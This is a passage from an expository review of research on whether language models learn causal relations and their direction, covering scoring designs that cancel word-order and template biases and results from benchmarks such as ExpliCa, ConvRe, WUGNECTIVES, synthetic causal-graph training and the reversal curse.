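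Jastrzębski and colleagues sorted the test triples for their own systems into thirds by distance from the training triples, which they measured with word vectors (lists of numbers that represent a word's typical contexts). On the random split, the neural network's F1 was 0.883 for the closest third and 0.725 for the farthest. The system that only fits words to relations fell from 0.866 to 0.674, barely above the score for accepting every triple. The distance measure is rough (its correlation with human judgements of novelty was between 0.22 and 0.47), but the drop is large and occurred for every system they tested.

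### One score for 34 relations

The reported 67.07% pools all the relations, so without a separate score for Causes, a model's performance on causal triples could vary widely. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of the test triples are causal. A model that ranked these at chance (33.3%) would need 70.8% on the others to reach the reported figure. A model that failed every causal triple would need 74.5% on the rest.

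The entailment data show how this can happen. *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference* reports that RoBERTa, trained on all the kinds of pair together, scored 77.7 on the full test set, 84.8 on telling paraphrases from unrelated statements, and 46.4 on direction. Directional pairs were the smaller group, so they hardly affected the total. The 2020 test could easily have avoided this problem with a separate score for Causes, since every triple already had a relation label.

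### Scoring four sentences

Some of these problems disappear if the researcher scores four sentences instead of three. Two are true, "accident causes injury" and its converse "injury is caused by accident", and two are false, "injury causes accident" and "accident is caused by injury". Suppose the total log probability of each sentence is a sum of a few terms. The terms are a for the active template or p for the passive one, x for beginning with "accident" or y for beginning with "injury", and r for the amount the model adds because it has learned the relation. The numbers below are invented, with a = −20, p = −24, x = 0 and y = −3.

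| Statement | True? | Log probability | Relation not learned (r = 0) | Relation learned (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accident causes injury | yes | a + x + r | −20 | −18 |
| injury is caused by accident | yes | p + y + r | −27 | −25 |
| injury causes accident | no | a + y | −23 | −23 |
| accident is caused by injury | no | p + x | −24 | −24 |

Now add up the true statements and subtract the false ones:

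D = (a + x + r) + (p + y + r) − (a + y) − (p + x) = 2r

Each template and each word order occurs once on the true side and once on the false side, so a model's preferences for particular templates or word orders cancel, whatever their size. With the invented numbers, D is −47 + 47 = 0 for the model that has not learned the relation and −43 + 47 = 4 for the one that has.

A single comparison would have been misleading for either model. The model without the relation scores "accident causes injury" at −20 and "accident is caused by injury" at −24, so it would pass a test that compared only these two statements. The model with the relation gives the true statement "injury is caused by accident" a lower score than either false one, so a researcher who looked only at this statement would conclude that the model had learned nothing.

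Language models can give different answers to the same question when it is worded differently. Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-3 wrongly preferred "it was crowded" to "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because". When they reversed the sentences, GPT-3 correctly gave "the bar closed" a higher probability after "It was 3 AM so" than after "It was crowded so".

Another advantage of the four sentences is that a model that ignores word order gets a D of zero, because "accident causes injury" and "injury causes accident" consist of the same words and receive equal scores. COPA doesn't have this advantage. According to *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (2022), RoBERTa still answered 78% of COPA questions correctly after the researchers shuffled the words within each answer.

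The calculation requires total log probabilities because perplexity divides by the number of tokens. The passive sentences are longer, so with perplexity a preference for beginning with "accident" would count for more in the active sentences and would no longer cancel.

Fitting words to roles doesn't cancel either. Let c(w) now measure how well a word suits the role of cause and e(w) how well it suits the role of effect, in either template. Both true statements contain c(accident) + e(injury), and both false ones contain c(injury) + e(accident). If the model has also stored the two true sentences as strings, with bonuses m₁ and m₂, the result is

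D = 2r + 2[c(accident) − e(accident)] + 2[e(injury) − c(injury)] + m₁ + m₂

So a model with r = 0 can still get a positive D. Suppose its only nonzero role term is e(injury) = 2, because "injury" is a typical effect. Its four scores then match the last column of the table exactly, and no analysis of these four sentences can distinguish it from the model that has learned the relation.

### Re-paired and invented concepts

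To remove the role preferences, one can exchange concepts between facts. Take a second triple, (joke, Causes, laughter), and form the pairs accident–laughter and joke–injury. Compute D for all four pairs, and then

E = D(accident, injury) + D(joke, laughter) − D(accident, laughter) − D(joke, injury)

The role terms in D consist of one part that depends only on the cause and one that depends only on the effect. Every concept appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign in E, so these parts cancel. Two invented models show the difference:

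| Pair | D if the model only fits words to roles | D if it has learned the relations |
|---|---|---|
| accident, injury | 4 | 4 |
| joke, laughter | 4 | 4 |
| accident, laughter | 3 | 0 |
| joke, injury | 5 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 8 |

The strength of association between two concepts doesn't matter here, because it is the same in all four sentences about a pair and cancels out of D. But the researcher has to check that the new pairs are not causal by accident, since many random pairs of ordinary events can be linked by a plausible causal story.

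Vylomova and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize relations between words from the difference between their word vectors. A classifier for part–whole relations such as (airplane, cockpit) accepted so many random pairs, for instance (series, radio), that only 13% of the pairs it accepted were right. It had mostly learned what sort of words occur in such pairs. The researchers then added pairs in the wrong order to the training data, along with pairs whose second word came from another pair of the same relation. After this, 95% of the pairs the classifier accepted were right, but the share of true pairs it found fell from 96% to 84%. The experiment shows how well these controls work for classifiers on top of word vectors, but it included no causal pairs and did not test how a language model would do on the controls.

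Re-pairing does not remove the effect of stored triples. Hardly anybody writes "accident causes laughter", so the bonuses m₁ and m₂ apply only to the original facts and remain in E. Removing them requires concepts that no training text mentions. A researcher can invent two words, such as "zarn" and "plick", tell the model that zarn causes plick, and test it only in the passive. The true statement is then "plick is caused by zarn" and the false one "zarn is caused by plick". The model has seen neither. If it has stored only the word order of "zarn causes plick", this will, if anything, favour the false statement, which also begins with "zarn".

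With only two sentences, a preference for one of the invented words could still decide the result, because one of them may simply look more like the name of a disease. The researcher can deal with this by telling a second copy of the model the opposite, that plick causes zarn. Let z be the preference for the sentence that begins with "zarn" and q the preference for the one that begins with "plick". The difference between the true and the false statement is then

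first copy: (q + r) − z

second copy: (z + r) − q

and the two add up to 2r. Role preferences cancel in the same way, since each word is the cause in one copy and the effect in the other. Experiments with invented events rely on controls of this kind, though what they measure is whether a model can turn round a relation that somebody has just stated. Whether it has done the same with the many sentences about car accidents in its training text is a separate question, and the answer may depend on how often that text states the relation in each direction.

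## Later tests that keep the events fixed and change the relation

Guan and colleagues drew their wrong relations at random, so their models rarely had to reject a relation that resembled the right one. Later researchers chose the alternatives more carefully. One difficult alternative to a causal relation is a temporal one, because causes come before their effects. If the accident caused Tom's injury, then "the accident happened, then Tom was injured" is also true. Another is the same causal relation with cause and effect swapped.

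### Four connectives in two orders

In *ExpliCa*, Miliani, Auriemma and colleagues (2025) compared causal with temporal relations. They collected 600 pairs of short English sentences, each describing an event. They chose 200 pairs as probably causal, 200 as only temporal, and 200 as sharing a topic without being causally or temporally connected. They joined every pair, in both orders, with each of "so", "because", "then" and "after", which makes 600 × 4 × 2 = 4,800 items.

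| Connective | Relation | Event mentioned first |
|---|---|---|
| so | causal | the cause |
| because | causal | the effect |
| then | temporal | the earlier event |
| after | temporal | the later event |

For example, "there was an accident, so Tom was injured" and "Tom was injured, because there was an accident" are converse statements, and both are true. "There was an accident, because Tom was injured" is a reversed statement, which differs from the first only in its connective.

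Miliani and colleagues removed other clues from the sentences. They left out verbs such as "cause" and "result", and they repeated nouns where a writer would normally use a pronoun. For example, they paired "The coffee was bitter" with a sentence in which the child spits out "the coffee" rather than "it", because the pronoun would reveal which sentence came first. They acknowledge that this makes the sentences somewhat stiff.

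They then asked 15 native English speakers to rate each item from 1 (unsuitable connective) to 10 (suitable). For each pair in each order, the connective with the highest average became the right answer. If no connective averaged above 6 and the mean was below 5, they labelled the pair unrelated. Of the 1,200 ordered pairs, 424 were causal, 424 temporal and 352 unrelated.

The researchers ran two checks on co-occurrence. The first measured how strongly the nouns, verbs and adjectives of one sentence are associated with those of the other in a large web corpus. The average association did not differ significantly between the causal, temporal and unrelated groups (p = 0.43 and p = 0.40 on two versions of the measure), so pair co-occurrence should not help a model tell the groups apart. The second check, which is closer to triple co-occurrence, counted how often the two verbs appear with the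 connective between them in another web corpus (for instance "listen", "after" and "turn up"). The researchers sorted the items by this count into four groups, from rare to frequent, and the models did about equally well on all four. A verb triple is a crude stand-in for a whole sentence, but the result counts against the idea that models simply choose the most common combination of verbs and connective.

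### The scores

Miliani and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Falcon, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and two commercial ones, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. For the open models, they computed the perplexity of the four sentences about each pair and took the connective in the sentence with the lowest value as the model's choice. They also prompted all seven models for a rating from 1 to 10, for the missing connective, or for the letter of the right connective in a list. The accuracies below cover the causal and temporal pairs, where random guessing among the four connectives would be right 25% of the time.

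The best score was 0.78, from GPT-4o when it rated the sentences after seeing a few examples. The open models averaged 0.63 when scored by perplexity, with Falcon highest at 0.66 and Qwen2.5 lowest at 0.59. When prompted, they averaged between 0.30 and 0.34, depending on the set-up.

Accuracy differs greatly between connectives, which the averages don't show. The table groups accuracy by the connective that people preferred, using the ratings the models gave after seeing examples.

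| Right connective | Five open models, perplexity | Falcon, perplexity | Falcon, ratings | GPT-4o, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| because | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| then | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| after | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

Measured by perplexity, the open models were good at recognising a causal link when the sentence followed the order of events, and worse when the effect came first. Both orders contain the same cause and effect, so a model that could use the causal relation should do about equally well on "so" and "because". Miliani and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge of causal relations is less general and abstract than people's.

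The models also mistook temporal links for causal ones, most often by choosing "so" where people preferred "then". One would expect this error from a model that has learned that two events occur in a certain order, but not whether the first causes the second. The scoring may exaggerate the problem, though, because the human label is the connective with the highest average rating, however small its lead. In one of the prompt's examples, James takes the phone and then calls Clara, and "so" would not be unreasonable there.

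The score of 0.19 for "after" is below chance, but it probably has more to do with the word than with the relation, since the same models got most of the "because" pairs right. In the printed examples, a comma precedes the connective, which is unusual before "after" and may make all such sentences improbable. This is the template preference g(k) from the earlier calculation, and choosing the lowest perplexity among four connectives does not remove it. The dataset contains the four sentences needed to cancel it, since every causal pair occurs with "so" and "because" in both orders, but Miliani and colleagues scored the connectives against each other instead.

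Falcon's ratings show a different artefact. The answer taken from them was "after" for almost every pair, which was right for 164 of the 848 pairs, an accuracy of 0.20. This may not reflect a bias towards "after", because if a model gives all four sentences the same rating, the answer depends on how the researchers break the tie. Format also caused trouble in the multiple-choice task, where Gemma scored 0.00 when it could reply freely and 0.51 when the software allowed only the listed letters. Guessing would give 0.25, so its free replies must not have been in an acceptable form.

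The prompt that asked for the missing connective is inconsistent as printed. It lists "thus" among the options, but its worked example gives "so" as the answer, and the researchers counted answers outside the list as wrong. GPT-4o scored only 0.44 on the "so" pairs in this task, even with examples. The mismatch can't fully explain this score, because GPT-4o scored only 0.47 on these pairs in the multiple-choice task, where "so" was on the list.

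### Why probabilities and answers can disagree

Miliani and colleagues expected a gap between the two measures because Hu and Levy had shown in 2023 that a model's prompted answers often do not match the probabilities it assigns to the sentences themselves. Hu and Levy illustrate the two measures with a sentence beginning "The keys to the cabinet". The direct measure compares the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. The prompted measure adds a question about which word is most likely to come next, then compares the probabilities of the same two words. A model that answered the question perfectly would give the same probabilities both times, but training does not guarantee this, because the loss scores predictions after each text separately, and a sentence and a question about it are different texts.

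For the accident, the direct measurement uses

P(injury | car accident causes)

and the prompt uses something like

P(Yes | Does a car accident cause injury?)

The probability a model assigns to a statement is high if similar sentences are common in the training text or if the model has generalised to them. The probability that it answers "Yes" when asked whether the statement is true also depends on whether it has learned to connect the question with the statement, and on how often "Yes" follows questions of this kind.

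Hu and Levy gave models four tasks, ordered by their distance from next-word prediction: predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing between two last words, judging whether a single sentence was good English, and saying which of two sentences was better. Prompted answers were more accurate when the model saw both sentences than when it judged one alone, at least among models that did better than chance. For causal statements, this suggests that "which is more reasonable, that accidents cause injury or that injury causes accidents?" would be a fairer question than "do accidents cause injury?". However, Hu and Levy tested grammar and plausibility, and they gave the models no worked examples.

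Hu and Levy propose describing the difference with two terms from linguistics. Competence is the knowledge a speaker has, and performance is how the speaker uses it on a given occasion. In a language model, competence would be the information in the probabilities of sentences, and performance would be the behaviour when prompted. Hu and Levy report that the linguist Roni Katzir rejects this distinction. Katzir argues that a model's behaviour reflects its competence directly, because a person can correct a slip with more time but a model always computes the same probabilities from the same text. Hu and Levy answer that examples in the prompt, or written reasoning before the answer, can also correct a model's errors.

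The results for ExpliCa support part of this. Miliani and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the smallest, accuracy by perplexity was about twice as high as accuracy by prompting. The gap closed with size, and the two were nearly equal at 14 billion parameters. Miliani and colleagues suggest that small models already have much of the knowledge but lack the scale to use it in their answers. Yet at 32 billion parameters prompted accuracy went on rising while accuracy by perplexity dropped slightly. If perplexity measured everything a model knows about these relations, prompting could not have overtaken it. More likely, both measures distort, perplexity through preferences for certain connectives and prompting through the demands of the question. (A further study, *Causal Tongue-Tie*, concerns answers that change with the format, *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026)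 having located the failure in the yes-or-no reply.)

GPT-4o, the best model in the study by Miliani and colleagues, is missing from this comparison because OpenAI did not give them the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity. It has only a prompted score.

### Relations with their direction redefined

ExpliCa tests at once which relation holds and which way it points. *An Investigation of LLMs' Inefficacy in Understanding Converse Relations* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2023) tests only the direction, with a benchmark called ConvRe. It has 1,240 triples with 17 relations, all taken from existing databases of facts.

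The test redefines a familiar relation in the prompt. Normally (x, has part, y) means that x has a part called y. In ten of the twelve prompt settings, the instruction instead states that it means y has a part called x. The model then gets a query such as (?, has part, hilt) and chooses between two paraphrases, "find an entity that has a part called hilt" and "find an entity that is a part of hilt". The first is correct under the usual definition (a sword would be an answer), and the second is correct under the redefinition. In a second task, the model gets a sentence and chooses the matching triple. Random guessing scores 0.5 on both tasks.

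With the usual definition, GPT-4 scored 0.987 on the first task. With the redefinition it scored 0.227, far below chance, so it did not merely become uncertain but mostly chose the paraphrase that fits the ordinary meaning of "has part". The pattern is clearest in Google's Flan-T5 models on the second task:

| Model | Usual definition | Redefined | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Small | 0.501 | 0.495 | 1.00 |
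| Flan-T5 Base | 0.512 | 0.502 | 1.01 |
| Flan-T5 Large | 0.773 | 0.212 | 0.99 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 0.906 | 0.178 | 1.08 |
| Flan-T5 XXL | 0.978 | 0.048 | 1.03 |
| GPT-4 | 0.936 | 0.171 | 1.11 |

A model that ignored the definition and always used the familiar meaning would get the redefined questions wrong about as often as it got the normal ones right, so its two scores would add up to about 1. The sums in the last column are close to 1. The larger Flan-T5 models had learned what the relation names usually mean and used those meanings regardless of the instruction, while the smallest had learned too little to be misled. Qi and colleagues likewise conjecture that larger models have stronger expectations from training, which conflict with the task.

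Part of the difficulty came from the wording. In a harder version of the first task, the researchers reworded the correct paraphrase ("find an entity that hilt contains") so that only the wrong one repeated the instruction's words, and GPT-4's score fell to 0.164. When they replaced the relation's name with a neutral "relation R" on a subset of the triples, GPT-4's score under the redefinition rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.561. This is only slightly better than guessing, but GPT-4 no longer preferred the wrong answer. With the usual definition, it still scored 0.985.

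GPT-4 could do the first task when the prompt gave it enough help. With three worked examples, it scored only 0.229 on the harder version. When the prompt also warned it about the order of the entities and had it write out its reasoning step by step, it scored 0.930. The same help brought it to only 0.527 on the second task. A score below chance therefore showed what the model did by default and, at least on the first task, did not show that it was unable to reverse a relation.

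The task is strange, and a person in a hurry might make the same mistakes. It tests whether a model follows a stated definition that conflicts with habit, which goes beyond knowing that "injury is caused by accident" and "accident causes injury" mean the same. The definition is in the prompt, unlike in the reversal curse, where a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". Most of the relations are not causal. They include "has part", "parent of", "owned by" and "made of", but not Causes, and the only plainly causal one, "side effect", has 8 of the 1,240 triples. Qi and colleagues note that they tested GPT-4 on only 328 triples in some settings, that the multiple-choice format may have lowered smaller models' scores, and that companies may change the models behind their services.

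### A relation, its inverse and an unrelated one

Efeoglu and Paschke (2026), in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, kept the relations' usual meanings and asked about direction in ordinary sentences. Their benchmark has 5,457 sentences and 27 relation labels, such as "father" and "child", from two existing collections, FewRel and TekGen. The model reads a sentence that mentions two things and picks the relation from the first to the second. The three options are the correct relation, its inverse, and an unrelated one. The researchers then asked for the relation from the second to the first, which makes the inverse the correct answer.

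These wrong answers are better than random ones. Noticing only that the two people are related isn't enough to reject the inverse, and the unrelated option tests whether the model has noticed that they are related at all. To test whether models relied on having read about the people, the researchers also replaced the names. In one version Niels Bohr became Devin Rodriguez, and in the other the two names became XXX and YYY.

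The tests covered five small open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. The scores are macro-F1, which averages F1 over the relations so that common ones do not dominate. The averages below cover all five models, with and without a definition of each relation in the prompt.

| Collection | Names | First to second | Second to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| FewRel | real | 35.0 | 54.1 |
| FewRel | invented | 33.2 | 49.4 |
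| FewRel | masked | 34.5 | 45.8 |
| TekGen | real | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| TekGen | invented | 56.9 | 53.1 |
| TekGen | masked | 59.9 | 47.0 |

On FewRel the models did much better in one direction than in the other, and the difference was significant for all three kinds of name. On TekGen it was significant only for masked names. Changing the names on FewRel lowered the average score across the two directions from 44.6 to 41.3 for invented names and 40.2 for masked ones. Familiarity with the people may therefore have helped a little, but most of the score did not depend on it. The TekGen figures are harder to interpret because the tests include 16 pairs of relations, but only 12 have any sentences.

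Individual scores varied far more than the averages. Qwen2.5-7B scored 2.72% on FewRel in the second direction without definitions and 69.56% with them. Guessing among three options would score far higher than 2.72%, so the model either systematically chose a wrong option or gave replies that didn't match the expected format. The score alone isn't enough to tell which.

The questions may also be flawed. In the researchers' own example, the sentence introduces Niels Bohr and his son Aage, and the model must give the relation from Aage to Niels Bohr. The expected answer is "child", presumably because Aage is the child of Niels Bohr, but "father" seems just as reasonable, because Niels Bohr is the father of Aage. Some prompts define "child" as meaning that the subject has the object as a child, which makes "father" the better answer. If many items are like this one, a careful reader would lose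 points. However, definitions raised the FewRel scores of four of the five models in this direction, so the example may not be typical.

Efeoglu and Paschke acknowledge that they did not count how many names the replacement software missed ("Aage" remains in the printed example) or check whether the new sentences still made sense, which matters for relations such as "father" that depend on a person's sex. They also say that the experiments are not direct evidence of memorisation. As in ConvRe, the relations concern family, works and membership, and hardly any are causal. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model keeps track of the direction of a relation when reading, which causal statements also require, but not whether it has learned which events cause which.

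### Recognising that a statement is causal

A model could also fail on causal statements because it does not distinguish them from other kinds of statement. Katz (2026) tested this in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* with 100 statements: 37 causal, 18 correlational and 45 non-causal. The causal group included sentences without a causal verb, such as "If it rains, the ground will get wet", and the correlational group included "As temperatures rose, the ice cream sales increased."

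Katz used surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability, which is lower for more probable tokens. Each prompt gave a statement and ended with "This statement expresses a causal relationship:". If "True" had lower surprisal than "False" as the next token, Katz counted the model as classifying the statement as causal. Katz also tried other pairs of answers, such as "Yes" and "No", and prompts with a full definition of causation, a short one or none.

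| Qwen2.5 model | Two answers, accuracy | Rating scale, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, instruction-tuned | 53.3% | 80.5% |
| 7B, instruction-tuned | 72.6% | 83.5% |
| 14B, instruction-tuned | 77.2% | 89.0% |
| 14B, not instruction-tuned | 73.8% | 87.8% |

Since 63 of the statements were not causal, a program that always answered "False" would score 63% in the first column. The smallest model scored below that, and the best scored 14 points above it. For the second column, Katz asked the models to rate the strength of the causal content from 1 to 5 or 1 to 9 and checked whether the rating with the lowest surprisal fell on the correct side of the middle. The same models did better on this version, perhaps because a scale leaves room for borderline cases. For "Students who study more tend to get better grades", most models leaned towards "True" when given only two answers, but their most likely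 rating on the scale was near the middle.

The low scores in the first column therefore fit the finding that models confuse causal links with weaker ones. But the second column suggests that some of this confusion comes from forcing models to choose, as it probably does with "so" and "then" in ExpliCa.

Katz tested whether models recognize that a statement expresses causation, even if the statement is false. "Injury causes car accident" expresses a causal relationship as clearly as "car accident causes injury", so the correct answer is "True" for both. A model can therefore do well on this test without knowing what causes what. Katz read probabilities instead of generated text, but the model still had to answer a question about a sentence, which Hu and Levy would class as prompting. One researcher wrote and labelled all the statements, and all the models belong to one family.

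### Made-up words

In all the tests so far except the masked-name version, the model could already have read about the events or people. *WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) excludes this by using invented words. It gives the model a connective and asks what follows about the things those words name, instead of giving it two events and asking for the connective.

For example, if a speaker says "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes," one can conclude that wugs are leafy vegetables. If the speaker hates leafy vegetables, one can conclude that they are not. With "although" the conclusions swap, since someone who prefers wugs although they hate leafy vegetables must think wugs are leafy vegetables. The model answers yes or no, except in items about which of two events came first, where it names one of the events. The researchers wrote 740 such statements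 and put each into 12 differently worded prompts, for a total of 8,880 items. They also balanced the invented words so that a bias toward "wug" could not raise the score. Guessing gives 50%.

One later test covered 17 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. On causal connectives such as "because" and "so", 13 models scored at least five points above chance both when the connective introduced the reason and when it introduced the result. Only one model scored above 75% in both cases. On connectives such as "although" and "even though", every model scored at chance, and some scored below chance when the connective opened the sentence.

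A model that paid attention only to "love" and "hate" would get every "because" item right, since in those items "love" goes with yes and "hate" with no. It would get every "although" item wrong. Scores above chance on "because" are therefore weak evidence that a model uses the word's meaning. A better test is whether the model changes its answer when "although" replaces "because", and the models did this unreliably. Their scores on "although" were mostly near 50% rather than near zero, so they were not simply following "love" and "hate" either.

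A similar shortcut exists for the order of events. Always naming the event mentioned first would be right 92.5% of the time on items with connectives such as "then" and "before", but only 56.4% of the time on items with connectives such as "after" and "once". The models' scores on the two groups differed considerably, though Brubaker and colleagues do not claim to know whether the models used this strategy.

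The frequency of a connective in a large training corpus did not predict how well the models handled it, so rarity doesn't explain the trouble with "although". Model size made little difference either. But when the researchers replaced the invented words with real ones, as in "Because I love fruits, I prefer mangos to kale", accuracy rose, and larger models did better than smaller ones. A model can answer this version from the fact that mangos are fruits, without using the connective. Larger models had evidently learned more about mangos and kale, but they were no better at working out from "because" what a wug must be. On tests of relations between familiar concepts, such as accidents and injury, larger models may therefore score higher because they have learned more facts, not because they handle the relation better.

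The invented words are not completely new to a model, because it splits them into familiar pieces, and the items depend on the meanings of "love", "hate" and "prefer" as well as on the connective. The researchers acknowledge both limitations. They also had to score the best model differently, because it reasoned in text before answering, while for the other models they only compared the probabilities of the possible answers. The best model was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained further on written reasoning from the larger DeepSeek-R1. It beat the two other Qwen2.5 models of its size on everything except "although" and similar connectives.

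### Which models the evidence covers

A search found no runs of these tests on the frontier models of 2026. The largest models tested in these studies are GPT-4 (the March 2023 version) and GPT-4o, which Miliani and colleagues queried between November 2024 and January 2025. The studies by Katz, by Efeoglu and Paschke, and by Brubaker and colleagues used models with at most 14 billion parameters. Miliani and colleagues left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 because they lacked the money to test them, and they say these models may have an advantage.

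Current models probably do better on these tests. Written reasoning, together with examples and a hint, raised GPT-4's score from 0.229 to 0.930 on one of the ConvRe tasks, and the reasoning model was the best in WUGNECTIVES. Current models reason at much greater length, so the scores above almost certainly understate how well they could answer such questions. This does not apply to perplexity tests, because a model does not reason before it assigns a probability to "injury" after "car accident causes". Researchers can test whether larger models have also improved on perplexity only where they have access to the probabilities.

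## Experiments that control what the model has read

A model may prefer "car accident causes injury" because its training text contained that sentence many times, or because it inferred the relation from text that only described crashes and hospitals. Searching the training text for every relevant statement takes a lot of work, even when the text is public. If researchers invent the events and write every sentence about them, any preference must come from those sentences or from a bias the model already had.

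Joshi, Saparov and colleagues used this method in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024) to test whether a model can infer causal relations that no sentence states. People routinely do this. For example, someone who reads that it rained, that the sidewalk was wet, and that it would have stayed dry without the rain will conclude that the rain made it wet.

### A hidden graph of 100 events

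Joshi and colleagues began with a causal graph of 100 events, with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. A second graph sorted the events into 12 types and ordered the types in time so that causes came before their effects. The model received only sentences that a program generated from the two graphs, in which the events were called simply "event1" to "event100".

| Relation | Example | What follows about causes |
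|---|---|---|
| temporal | event7 preceded event8 | event8 did not cause event7 |
| spatial | event3 and event4 did not happen in the same place | neither caused the other |
| counterfactual | if event5 did not occur, and event9 has no other causes, would event9 still happen? yes | event5 does not cause event9 |

If the answer in the last row were "no", event5 would be a cause of event9. The spatial rule held in the generated data, but it is a simplification, since causes can act at a distance through a chain of other events.

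The researchers then continued training Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023, on 36,000 short passages made of such sentences. In the main experiments, no passage stated that one event caused another. Most of the results below come from the version with 7 billion parameters.

To measure which causal statement a model accepted, Joshi and colleagues used probabilities instead of prompting. All their test templates ended in an event, so they took the probability of the last event number and averaged it over up to six templates:

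score(X causes Y) = average over templates of P(last event number | rest of the sentence)

The templates include "event1 can cause event2" and "event2 is caused by event1". The score leaves out the relation words, so a common template has no advantage over a rare one. In most tests, the model's answer was the highest-scoring of three options: X causes Y, Y causes X, or no causal relation.

### Word order in place of causes

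In one version of the training data, every temporal sentence named the earlier event first ("X preceded Y"), and in another, the later event first ("Y followed X"). Both versions contain the same information, so a model that used it should give the same answers whichever version it was trained on. The table shows how often the models chose "X causes Y" for pairs where X did cause Y in the hidden graph.

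| Training sentences | Test names X first ("X causes Y") | Test names Y first ("Y is caused by X") |
|---|---|---|
| "X preceded Y" | 92.59% | 1.85% |
| "Y followed X" | 0% | 100% |

The models had learned which event number comes first in a sentence, and nothing about time. After reading "event1 preceded event2", a model gives "2" a high probability whenever a sentence begins with event1. It therefore correctly scores "event1 causes event2" above "event2 causes event1", but wrongly scores "event1 is caused by event2" above "event2 is caused by event1". Joshi and colleagues call this the position heuristic.

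They checked this by replacing the causal templates with unrelated ones such as "X is related to Y". After training on "X preceded Y", the model preferred the familiar order 98.14% of the time when the test named X first and 0.92% when it named Y first, almost the same as before. Training on spatial sentences had a similar effect. When the training sentences always named X first and the test kept that order, the model chose "X causes Y" for 90.5% of the pairs in which neither event caused the other, and the correct answer for 3.0%.

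Larger versions of the model, up to 70 billion parameters, did no better. But when a tenth of the training sentences used the other order, the gap between the two test orders shrank considerably.

Joshi and colleagues suspect that models acquire this habit during pretraining. They took 40 well-known causal pairs, such as smoking and cancer, and searched the Pile, a large public collection of training text. Where cause and effect appeared within 50 characters of each other, the cause came first 60.77% of the time, a much weaker tendency than in the experiment, where the order never varied. The heuristic also depended on repetition. In a run with an eighth as many passages, the model trained on "X preceded Y" scored 52.77% and 35.18% on the two test orders, and the gap was widest for the pairs it had read about most often.

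### Results with mixed word order

When the researchers mixed both orders in training and in the test, the model had to use the relation itself.

| Training sentences | Correct conclusion | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| temporal | Y does not cause X | 76.85% | 50% |
| spatial | neither causes the other | 84.5% | 33.3% |
| counterfactual | X causes Y | 28.70% | 33.3% |
| counterfactual | X does not cause Y | 53.5% | 50% |
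| all three kinds | X causes Y | 63.88% | 33.3% |
| all three kinds | neither causes the other | 47.5% | 33.3% |

The test sets presumably had 108 causal pairs and 200 unrelated pairs, because the percentages for each set all correspond to whole numbers out of that total. Sampling error would then be about four points. The temporal and spatial results are far above chance, but neither counterfactual result can be distinguished from guessing.

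The failure on counterfactuals is striking because only they, of the three kinds of sentence, imply a causal relation. Joshi and colleagues take it as a reason to doubt that the models understand causality. The sentence format may partly explain the failure. Only the final "yes" or "no" distinguishes a cause from a non-cause, and it comes after both event numbers. Training therefore teaches the model to predict "no" from a pair of events, whereas the test requires it to predict one event from the other. The larger models did better than chance at recognising that X does not cause Y, but no model of any size did better than chance at recognising that X causes Y.

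### The post hoc fallacy

The temporal score of 76.85% has two possible explanations. The model may have validly inferred that a later event cannot cause an earlier one. Or it may have taken "X preceded Y" as a sign that X causes Y, which would also lead it to reject "Y causes X". The second inference is the post hoc fallacy.

Joshi and colleagues counted how often a model trained only on temporal sentences in mixed order chose "X causes Y". All three sizes of Llama 2 did so more often than the 33.3% expected from guessing, and the rate rose with size. When the 7-billion-parameter model had to choose between "X causes Y" and "X does not cause Y", it chose the first in 71.29% of cases.

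The test pairs were causal in the hidden graph, so "X causes Y" was true of all of them. The researchers still counted that answer as an error because the model had read nothing that justified it. They couldn't have done this with real events, since the model might have read the causal fact elsewhere, and the answer would have counted as a success. The fallacy may also explain the 63.88% for the model trained on all three kinds of sentence, because the temporal sentences alone push it towards "X causes Y". Models made a similar error with real events in ExpliCa, where they chose "so" for pairs that people had joined with "then".

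To stop the model from inferring causation from order, Joshi and colleagues added explicit statements about some of the pairs, such as "event10 can cause event12" or "event6 does not cause event8". On causal pairs without such a statement, the model then chose "no causal relation" more often than "X causes Y". It no longer treated order as proof of causation, but its new answer was wrong for these pairs according to the graph. Knowing only that X came before Y is not enough to tell whether X causes Y, but the options did not include an answer saying so.

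### The reversal curse

A model that learns word order should also have trouble stating a fact in reverse, and Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found this in *The Reversal Curse*. They used GPT-4 to invent celebrities and trained language models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with each fact in 30 different wordings. For some celebrities the name always came first, and for others the description did. For a third group both orders appeared, so that the models could learn that such facts are reversible.

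When the largest model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, had read facts with the description before the name, it gave the correct name from the description 96.7% of the time and the correct description from the name 0.1% of the time. For facts with the name first, it scored 50.0% on questions in the same order and 0.0% on questions in the reverse order.

The model might have learned the fact without being able to state it when prompted, so Berglund and colleagues also compared probabilities. If it had learned the fact, then given a description, it should assign the correct name a higher probability than a random name from the training data. They found no significant difference in twelve comparisons across four sizes of GPT-3. In one run of the largest model, for example, the mean log probability was −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for a random one.

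The models could reverse statements given in the prompt, but not those they had seen only in training. Given the sentence in one order and a few worked examples, even the smallest GPT-3, with 350 million parameters, correctly answered at least 96.67% of the questions in the other order.

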